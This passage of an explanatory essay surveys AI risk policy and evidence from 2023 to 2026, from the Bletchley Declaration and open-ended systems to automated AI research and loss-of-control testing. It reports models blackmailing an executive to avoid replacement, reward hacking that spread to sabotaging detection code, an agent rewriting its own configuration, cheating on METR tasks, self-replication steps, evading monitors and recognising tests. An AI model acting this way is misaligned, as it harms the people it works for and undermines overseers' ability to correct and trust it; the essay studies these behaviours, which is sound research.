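The conclusion follows only if it includes the word "may". This qualified claim is enough to justify more research, as the UK government concluded, and probably more testing, but not the most burdensome measures. Anderljung and colleagues wanted licences only where evidence suggested a risk of large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. But regulators may not be able to get such evidence until they have the power to inspect the companies. The proposal to begin with standards and reporting duties, and to consider licences later, is a reasonable response to this problem.

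### Objections at the time

Critics could reply that a chatbot adds nothing to what anyone can find with a web search. The UK government said it remained unclear whether the models helped more than existing tools in biology and chemistry, because studies had not yet compared them. Anderljung and colleagues accepted the same standard, counting an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increased the risk of harm compared with not having it.

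This objection succeeded as a criticism of the evidence in 2023. In a later review, NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, still found too little evidence about the added risks of open-weight dual-use models to justify restricting them, though it wanted to keep that option for the future. But the objection concerns only the information that models give to people. It does not apply to agents that carry out tasks themselves, which a search engine cannot do, or to loss of control.

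Many experts thought loss of control very unlikely. Others disagreed, and the UK government's paper cited warnings of catastrophe from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The number of famous names on each side settles little, because nobody has observed a loss of control, and some researchers doubted that anyone could assess such scenarios. The paper argued that the risk deserved research whatever its likelihood. That argument is sound as long as the research costs little compared with the possible harm, but it doesn't help decide how much to sacrifice for safety.

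Some critics also thought that talk of losing control distracted from harms that AI was already causing. The UK paper cited Emily Bender and Alex Hanna's article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. Someone could accept every step of the argument and still share this objection, because it is about where attention and money should go.

As a partial answer, the UK government suggested that discrimination by a biased model can count as a failure of alignment, because the system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Better methods for specifying goals and testing models might then help job applicants today as well as reduce the chance of catastrophe later. The overlap is limited, however. Licensing the most powerful general-purpose models would not stop a simple hospital algorithm from recommending the wrong prescription, so governments still have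 to decide how to divide their effort.

### Bletchley and the American definition

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", through misuse or problems of control. They said this was partly because the models' capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

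The governments thus accepted much of the argument, including the claim that nobody fully understands what the models can do. They also said that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring their safety, including through testing. They did not say that developers lack the incentive to meet this responsibility, and they created no binding duties. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to meet again in 2024.

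The United States had gone further two days before the summit. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model". The term covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and applicable in a wide range of contexts, that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Biden's successor revoked the order in January 2025.

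Biden gave three examples of such tasks. Two were familiar from the dual-use debate: making it substantially easier for non-experts to create or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and enabling powerful cyber attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The third was "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

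Anderljung and colleagues had listed almost the same abilities in July, including "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's wording is so close that the officials who drafted it probably drew on the July paper or a common source. The officials left out the paper's other example, personalised disinformation.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous use, because others could easily remove them. Paul Scharre explained in a 2023 commentary for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that once someone has the trained model, they can remove its refusals with a little further training that costs a few hundred dollars.

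Classifying evasion of human control as "dual use" combined the two older worries in one legal term, but the term fits evasion less well, since hardly anyone has an honest use for a model that escapes oversight. It makes more sense for the skills behind evasion, because a model that can predict what a reader will believe can use that ability to teach as well as to deceive. The definition was also based on capability, so it covered a model that could deceive its overseers even if it had no tendency to do so.

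## 2020 to 2026: systems built to keep producing new things

The UK government's 2023 argument starts from the range of tasks that people give a model. Researchers who study open-ended systems have made the stronger claim that a system meant to keep producing new things is unpredictable by design, because a developer who could predict all its results would have no reason to run it.

### Creativity and control

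*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, a 2020 paper by Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman, explains this problem by comparing two kinds of computer search. In directed search, the designer writes down a measure of success and the computer keeps whatever scores best. In open-ended search, the designer creates conditions in which many different things can arise and waits to see what does. One of the paper's examples is Tierra, which began with a single hand-written program that copied itself in a shared memory, and in which parasites evolved, followed by parasites of those parasites.

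The designer of such a search has only indirect control over its results. The three researchers illustrated this by treating biological evolution as if someone had started it to create a beneficial intelligence. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans. Humans pursue food and sex, which used to lead to reproduction, rather than reproduction itself, and many use birth control. A search can therefore reward something its designer doesn't want and produce agents that pursue something it never rewarded.

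Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman did not treat every such gap as a fault. Much of what people value, such as love, justice and creative work, would disappear if everyone tried only to have as many descendants as possible. That is a fair point about humans, but it offers little comfort to anyone who wants to keep control of an AI system, because if evolution had had a designer, that designer would have lost control of humans.

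The evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the intended problem. The researchers suggested small experiments, such as copying a search halfway through and continuing each copy with different random numbers to see how much the results differ. They made "few confident recommendations" about safety.

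### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, 2024) formally defines open-endedness. The definition involves a system that produces a series of outputs, such as designs or game strategies, and an observer who tries to predict later outputs from earlier ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

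Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later output T′ > T with

L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T,

L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning at any point, some later output will always be harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the outputs always improves the prediction. For example, an engineer who has studied ten aircraft designs from such a system might predict the 20th design with an error of 2 and the 30th with an error of 3, and some later designs would produce even larger errors. If she studied 25 designs, her error for the 30th might fall from 3 to 1.

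The definition excludes systems that are merely random. A television showing static soon stops being novel, because once an observer recognizes the static, there is nothing more to learn. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier ones don't help an observer predict the next. Whether a system meets the definition also depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft designs, and an alien who already knew everything about flight would find nothing new in them.

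A system can satisfy the novelty condition while becoming only imperceptibly harder to predict, because errors of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on keep rising but never reach 1. The learnability condition is too strict for any real observer to meet, since people forget and some examples mislead. Hughes and colleagues proposed a looser version in which extra experience may occasionally make a prediction worse. They also allowed for systems that are open-ended only for a time. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants, stopped showing much novelty after about a month of training.

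### Why superhuman AI might need this

By definition, a superhuman AI would perform a wide range of tasks better than any human. Hughes and colleagues reasoned that it would have to find solutions people don't already have, and that people could benefit from those solutions only if they could learn from them. They doubted that an AI could learn to find new solutions from a fixed collection of human writing, because people seldom record how they arrived at a discovery. The system would have to try things, look at the results and try again, as scientists do.

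Their clearest example is AlphaGo, which kept producing new strategies, though only in Go. It improved by playing against itself, and its strategies surprised the best human players. Those players improved by studying the strategies, but after further training AlphaGo produced new ones that beat them again.

The argument is convincing for a system that makes discoveries, but less so for superhuman ability in general. A program that diagnosed every known medical condition more reliably than any doctor would be superhuman at diagnosis without producing anything new.

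Hughes and colleagues did not count models trained on fixed data as open-ended. An observer who could learn everything in the data would eventually find nothing new in the model's output, as with the static. A model can still seem endlessly novel to a human, because no human can remember that much. They conceded that companies retrain their models on new data, including conversations with users, and that a model could in principle keep recombining ideas in its prompt if something outside it checked the results. Developers now also use reinforcement learning, so "trained on fixed data" describes models less well in 2026 than it did in 2024.

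Learnability is the most important part of the definition for oversight. If a system's outputs become too complex for people to follow, it is no longer open-ended for human observers, and nobody can give it informed guidance, even though it may be more capable than before. Hughes and colleagues therefore argued that a good open-ended system would have to teach its human overseers as it went along.

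### When a safety assessment goes out of date

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argued in *Position*, a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, that safety work must come before anyone deploys open-ended agents. They adopted the 2024 definition and listed seven risks. The outputs become harder to predict, and guidance that suited the system early on stops fitting it. The system's goals may drift after someone has checked them. Small differences early in a run can grow, so investigators can't easily reproduce a result or trace its cause. The search may also waste resources. FunSearch, a program that looks for mathematical results, took about a million attempts to find a useful method for packing items into bins. New results could arrive faster than society can absorb them or decide who is responsible for them.

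The last item on the list is a trade-off between speed, novelty and safety, in which improving any two worsens the third. Sheth and colleagues call it structural, but they only illustrate it and don't derive it. A laboratory that hired more reviewers might become safer without becoming slower or less inventive, though it would spend more on staff.

They also gave a formal condition for a failed safety certification. Let R(t, T) be the harm that an observer who has seen t outputs expects from output T, and let ε be the highest acceptable level. Certification fails if, for some T and some later T*,

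R(t, T) ≤ ε but R(t, T*) > ε.

A system might propose a new industrial process every day to a company that accepts an expected loss of up to £1,000 per process. On day 10, the company's engineers judge that process 20 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a £500,000 accident, so its expected loss is £500, which is within the limit. Process 200 will be less like anything they know, and they put its chance of the same accident at 1 in 100. Its expected loss is £5,000, so an approval based on process 20 should not cover process 200.

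In this example the engineers make both estimates on day 10. They can already see that process 200 is too risky, so they can refuse to approve anything that far ahead. It would be more worrying if on day 10 they expected a loss of only £500 from process 200 as well, and raised the figure to £5,000 on day 199, after seeing many more processes. The published condition doesn't count this as a failure, because it compares two estimates made at the same time. A condition that caught it would compare estimates of the same output made at different times:

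R(10, 200) ≤ ε but R(199, 200) > ε.

In both cases the remedy is to assess the system repeatedly, as Sheth and colleagues recommend. Neither condition is unique to open-ended systems, since a bridge that is safe today may not be safe in fifty years. But bridge inspectors know roughly how often to return because they know roughly how fast steel corrodes, and nobody has comparable knowledge about an open-ended AI system.

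### From novelty to harm

Novelty makes outputs less predictable, but it doesn't make them more harmful. A system that composed ever stranger music could satisfy the definition indefinitely without endangering anyone. AlphaGo's surprising moves were also harmless, because it could only play Go. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

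An unpredictable system is therefore dangerous only if it can reach seriously harmful outputs and these take effect before anyone stops them. This depends on the field and on how people use the results. In chemistry, the drug-discovery experiment showed that software can find harmful candidates, although its makers had told it to look for them. An unpredictable search can still be fairly safe if a chemist reviews each candidate before anyone makes it. The review becomes less useful as the candidates become harder to understand or too numerous to check.

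Sheth and colleagues support their warning with incidents involving OpenClaw, a widely used AI agent. In one, the agent had been instructed to ask before acting, but it lost that instruction when its working memory filled up and began deleting a user's emails. This memory failure happened in an ordinary task and has little to do with novelty. In another, more relevant report, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Sheth and colleagues present these cases as precursors and say that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use.

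Open-ended search can also make other systems safer, for example by generating varied attacks that reveal a model's weaknesses before release. Sheth and colleagues accept this benefit but argue that the search itself still needs safety analysis.

### AI research done by AI

AI research is the most important place to look for the missing premise. Hughes and colleagues' everyday example of an open-ended system was a research laboratory whose papers a student elsewhere reads. If AI systems do the work of a laboratory that studies AI, one result may be an AI system that is better at research. The laboratory's products are then not confined the way moves in Go are confined to the game.

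In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on the use of AI in research. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some experts regarded this use as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. Others thought it could lead to a dramatic acceleration and to systems that pose extreme risks.

Outsiders can't use public tests to determine how much a model speeds up Anthropic's work, because such tests measure only what the model can do, as the company's *When AI builds itself* points out. Anthropic's internal evidence has also been thin at times. In early 2026, the company judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy, so this judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*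 by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

In September 2026 Anthropic published more systematic figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It reported that Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 devised by the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at this level AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI at least collaborates with people. None was at level 5, where AI works without human involvement.

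All these figures are self-reported, and an AI system helped produce them. An agent based on Claude sorted about 15,000 tasks into levels, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, so errors in Claude's judgement of its own role could distort the result. The 26% share could also be misleading if employees had moved to new kinds of work that the index missed, but Anthropic found no increase in such work since January. Even if the share is accurate, it does not mean that research is going 26% faster, because faster programming may save little time overall if people still have to choose the experiments and wait for computers to run them.

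Human supervision can also mean that people review very little of the work themselves. Anthropic said about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reached a person. These figures, again the company's own, may reflect efficient filtering, but people can catch a new kind of problem this way only if the automated filters flag it.

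### Is the pace feeding itself?

Anthropic has said that it found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. AP (2026) reported that an independent group concluded in November 2026 that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The two findings are compatible, because a company can also speed up by hiring people and buying more computing power.

The group was evidently METR, which published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on the same day. The assessment is better evidence than a company's account of itself, but outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and said that both its own researchers and Anthropic's remained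 significantly uncertain.

A company can double its speed once and then settle at the new pace. It would be far more consequential if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this "self-sustaining acceleration": AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay the same. In their basic model, it happens when

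a + b × c > 1.

Here a is the percentage change in new algorithmic progress when existing algorithms are 1% better. In most industries a is well below 1, because the easy ideas run out. Similarly, b is the percentage by which AI capabilities improve when algorithms are 1% better, and c is the percentage by which algorithmic progress increases when capabilities improve by 1%.

With invented values of a = 0.4, b = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the total is 0.8, and each further 1% improvement takes longer than the one before. If AI becomes more useful in research and c rises to 1.4, the total is 1.1, and each further 1% takes less time for as long as the values hold. They might not, because progress may come to depend on something AI can't supply, such as data, computing power for experiments, or good human judgement about what to try.

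Using published data, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain was 9%. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain would multiply productivity by about 2.4, while a 15% gain would multiply it by about four. They concluded that acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, but that the feedback behind it was getting stronger and might pass the threshold in the near future. The 9% is based on gains reported by engineers, so errors in those reports would affect it, and Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are uncertain.

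Speed alone would also not show when the threshold had been passed. In a separate model from *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), improvements can begin to amplify one another before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid without any such amplification. The doubling at Anthropic could therefore have occurred whether or not the threshold had been passed. Cunningham and colleagues asked companies to publish information that would help distinguish the two cases, including how fast their algorithms are improving and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

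Self-sustaining acceleration would leave less time to examine each model before it helped build the next, which would make the premise about harm more likely to hold. It would not by itself mean loss of control, because AI might become much better at improving AI without improving as much at other tasks, a possibility Cunningham and colleagues consider in detail.

### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued that the danger comes from building general-purpose agents, and pointed to experiments in which agents had deceived people or tried to preserve themselves. They proposed that developers instead build "Scientist AI", a non-agentic system that helps people understand things but doesn't act for them. It could speed up research, including research on AI safety, and serve as a guardrail that checks the actions of agents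 that others still build.

The Scientist AI proposal addresses loss of control at its source, because a system that pursues no goals has no reason to resist interruption. Keeping it that way is difficult, because someone could build an agent around a non-agentic model by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out each answer.

The proposal also offers less protection against misuse, because dual-use knowledge is just as useful to an attacker when it comes from a system without goals. If used as a guardrail, Scientist AI would face the specification problem in deciding what counts as harm, as well as the same unfamiliar cases that make open-ended agents hard to assess.

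Scientist AI has the same commercial weakness as the restricted models that the UK government discussed, because customers will pay for work done without supervision. A non-agentic system might still be good enough for much scientific work, where a person has time to read the answer before acting on it. It would be at the greatest disadvantage in automated AI research, where companies gain the most by not waiting for a person to act.

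## 2024 to 2026: tests for unintended goals and dangerous autonomy

Bengio's case for Scientist AI depends on whether agents tend to undermine human control. Early in 2026, he said that several concerns, including deception and cheating, had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026).

Most of the new evidence comes from experiments in which researchers stage a situation where misconduct would help an agent, then record what the agent does. Active loss of control also requires the ability to succeed, and other researchers have measured that ability with long tasks and tests of self-replication.

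### Agents facing replacement

For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies a business goal and control of an email account at an invented firm. The emails revealed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. In another scenario, the firm's plans conflicted with the model's goal, and some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that Claude Opus 4 acted this way even after acknowledging that doing so was unethical.

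To find the cause, Anthropic varied the conditions. In some models, either a threat of replacement or a conflict of goals alone was enough to produce misconduct. With neither, the models hardly ever misbehaved. Telling them not to harm people or exploit private information reduced misconduct but didn't end it.

Critics reasonably call such scenarios contrived, because the emails put the affair and the deadline side by side and left the model few harmless ways to avoid replacement. Anthropic conceded both points and said it knew of no such case in real use. But it replied that models from different developers had behaved similarly, so one company's training was unlikely to be the cause.

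The 96% figure shows that safety training does not reliably prevent blackmail, but an employer can't use it to estimate how often an office agent will blackmail someone.

### Cheating that spreads

Later in 2025, Anthropic looked for a way such tendencies could arise by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where cheating earned a reward.

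The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the code in 12% of runs.

In one comparison, the researchers changed only the instructions given to the model during training. When the instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but most of its other misconduct disappeared. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to break rules also learns other behaviour that accompanies rule-breaking in human writing, and that permission to cheat weakens that association.

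This experiment is less contrived than the blackmail scenario because the training tasks were real. But the researchers supplied the documents about cheating and chose the vulnerable tasks, so the 12% figure is not an estimate of how often ordinary training produces a model that sabotages.

### Training known failures away

Developers who can find such failures in the laboratory may also be able to remove them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten failures to remove, including deception, sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety) and jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to drop its refusals. For each, the agents proposed training methods and data to improve several public safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

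The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. Starting the agents with ideas from human researchers brought no further gain.

These extra checks make it less likely that the agents found training that only raised the scores, as the boat-racing agent did with its targets. But all the checks look for failures that somebody has already described, which is why the title is limited to "well-characterized" ones. The agents would have no score to improve for an unintended goal that nobody has thought of. A significant reduction may also leave some failures in place, which is tolerable for flattery but less so for sabotage.

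### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomous ability is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

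METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results. A simple version of the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The chance is 80% when t equals h divided by 4^(1/k). If k were 1, a value chosen here for illustration, an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of under ten minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

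How much reliability a dangerous agent would need depends on how many chances it gets. If a task has a 10% chance of success and each attempt is independent, 20 attempts will succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

But attempts are often not independent. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

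METR (2026) used a revised set of 228 tasks to estimate horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, both 2025 models. The horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
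| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

The horizon rose from 60 minutes to 16 hours in little more than a year, doubling four times. Since 2019, it has doubled about every 196 days. In METR's January figures for models since 2024, it doubled every 89 days. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had made the values for recent models up to 20% too high. The first three rows of the table predate that correction, which is small compared with a sixteenfold rise.

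### Why 16 hours is the limit

To locate an agent's horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks that it completes, as Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The revised set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the rest. Once an agent completes most of the long tasks, different results on a few of them can greatly change the estimated horizon. METR therefore warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

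The choice of tasks also affects shorter horizons. The January revision raised GPT-5's from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model had not changed.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, said she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, but thought her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 already looked much too conservative. These views are consistent because even the low end of the interval for Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is about five times the estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

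When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated cheating attempts.

METR may underestimate what a model can do if it counts a cheat as a failure, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Recording cheating separately is useful for assessing loss-of-control risk, since cheating is evidence of both a tendency to break rules and some skill at doing so. METR noted that the wording of its instructions can affect how often models cheat.

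### Tidy tasks and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or endanger people. A computer scores every task, no other agents interfere, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. He also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that the people it timed probably took longer than someone who already knows the project would.

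OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

These results suggest a 50% horizon of less than four hours on OpenAI's own work, far below METR's latest figures. Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly misleads people about current abilities and their likely growth. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI estimated its own success rates and the two organisations tested different tasks. It is still a reason not to read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do any two-day job. But OpenAI's figures also rose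 quickly, doubling in seven months for the shorter tasks.

The more relevant measure depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer has a clear test of success, much like METR's tasks. An agent trying to stay out of human control for months would face people working against it, and a single mistake could end the attempt, conditions that are mostly absent from METR's tasks.

METR has since tried to close the gap. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which covers public models. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models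 also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A common explanation for this unevenness is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. If so, models could become skilled at programming and hacking well before they develop good judgement. That would delay the development of systems able to plan a long campaign against human control, but skilled and careless agents could still cause serious accidents.

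### Self-replication

Switching off an AI system does not stop copies it has already made on machines outside its developer's control. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, therefore tests whether models can complete individual steps of self-replication, such as obtaining computing power. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives success rates on these tests of about 5% for models in 2023 and about 60% for the best models in 2025.

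The institute cautioned that the tests took place in simplified settings and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. There they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If an attempt needed five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the whole attempt would succeed only about 8% of the time:

0.6^5 ≈ 0.08.

That calculation is an illustration rather than an estimate, because an agent might recover from a failed step or try again. Small changes in the success rate per step could also change the overall rate quickly. At 90% per step, the same attempt would succeed 59% of the time.

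### Combining tendency and ability

Evaluators often test a model's abilities separately from its tendencies. In September 2026, for example, METR (2026) examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but did not assess the model's alignment. A high score on either kind of test is hard to interpret without results from the other.

Huang and colleagues tried to combine them. In their framework, published in November 2026, they divide loss-of-control risk into three factors: misaligned motive, M, harm-enabling capability, C, and monitoring evasion, E. They split these into 13 aspects, including power-seeking, sycophancy, skill at cyber attack and deception, and measure them with 29 sets of tests. The overall score is

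M × C × E.

The overall score is the product of the scores for motive, capability and evasion, so a model that scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 gets 0.12. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Multiplication fits the idea that a system is dangerous only if it has both the tendency and the ability to cause harm. An average would give a harmless but very capable model a high score.

The 13 models tested scored between 0.06 and 0.17, and differences in ability did not fully explain their ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to failure. Turning on extended reasoning in three Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba raised their motive scores by 18% to 33%.

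To check the score, Huang and colleagues built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 variations each, for 400 cases. In one scenario, an agent short of memory on a shared computer could shut down other programs to make room for its own. A case counted as a failure only if the agent reached the harmful objective and another model, GPT-4.1, did not detect this when reviewing the record. Models' overall scores correlated with their average failure rates at r = 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none.

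### What a correlation of 0.84 can predict

Across whole models, the correlation is 0.84, so a straight line accounts for about 71% of the variation (0.84²). When Huang and colleagues compared individual models in individual scenarios, the correlation fell to 0.57, which accounts for about 32%. The score is therefore much better at ranking models than at predicting which model will fail in which situation.

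The sample of 13 models is also small. A standard calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.95 for the larger correlation. That interval may be too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent, and five of them are versions of Qwen that probably share much of their training.

A correlation doesn't measure how high the failure rates are. If every model failed half as often, r would still be 0.84. A developer therefore can't tell from the score whether 0.17 is dangerous or how much safer 0.06 is outside the simulation. None of the 13 models scored above 0.17, so the relationship might also change at higher values.

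Some scenarios measure obedience as much as independent goals. In one published example, the agent followed instructions to keep a secret copy of malicious software. A model that complies is unsafe, but its behaviour reveals little about what it would do without such instructions. The motive score has a similar weakness. It includes both sycophancy and power-seeking, so a model that flatters and a model that tries to gain power could get the same score.

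The framework also leaves out a deployed model's access and permissions, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts as a condition for loss of control. The simulations differ from real events such as those of summer 2026, when agents being tested reached outside systems. Huang and colleagues accept that simulations need to be more realistic, since waiting for a real loss of control would defeat the purpose.

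A harder test would be to freeze the formula now and use it to predict how future models will behave. Until someone does that, the score is most useful for deciding which models and scenarios to examine more closely and what to fix. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B against the motives on which it had scored worst, and its failure rate fell from 32% to 25%. Telling the monitoring model which kinds of evasion to expect lowered the rate to 22%.

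Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, which weakens all evidence from such tests. Transformer reports, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, that this also makes testing before release harder.

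## 2024 to 2026: help with biological and chemical weapons

An AI system can help someone make a weapon without having unintended goals, because the person supplies the intent. The risk depends on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what that person could do without it. Most public research on uplift concerns biology. There is less evidence on chemistry, and the 2022 experiment with toxic molecules did not measure uplift.

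### How an uplift study works

Researchers give two groups of people the same task. Both groups can use the internet, and one can also use language models. If chance decides who joins which group, a large enough difference in results is probably due to the models. Researchers often report it as a ratio:

uplift = success rate with models / success rate without them.

A ratio of 2 could mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%, so it is not very informative without the underlying rates.

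The choice of participants limits what a study can show. Novices are easy to recruit, and a model that made novices dangerous would add many potential attackers. But trained biologists may be more likely than novices to notice when a model is wrong, and they already have much more of the knowledge and skill needed to make a weapon, so results for one group don't carry over to the other. Volunteers in either group also don't have the motives or patience of a real attacker.

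The results also depend on the comparison group. Search engines now display AI-written answers, so researchers have to block these to create a group without AI. This comparison measures how much models add to the older internet, but not how much a new model adds to the previous year's models.

Researchers use a harmless substitute for the real task, which may be an exam, a written plan or laboratory work. Someone who writes a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. Researchers must also decide what counts as success. Finishing the whole task is the clearest measure, but researchers learn little if hardly anyone finishes. Partial progress is easier to detect, but someone who got only partway through the real task would not have a working weapon.

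These choices can change the result greatly. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology tasks that can be done entirely on a computer. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. A laboratory trial published the same month had a very different result.

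### The studies of early 2024

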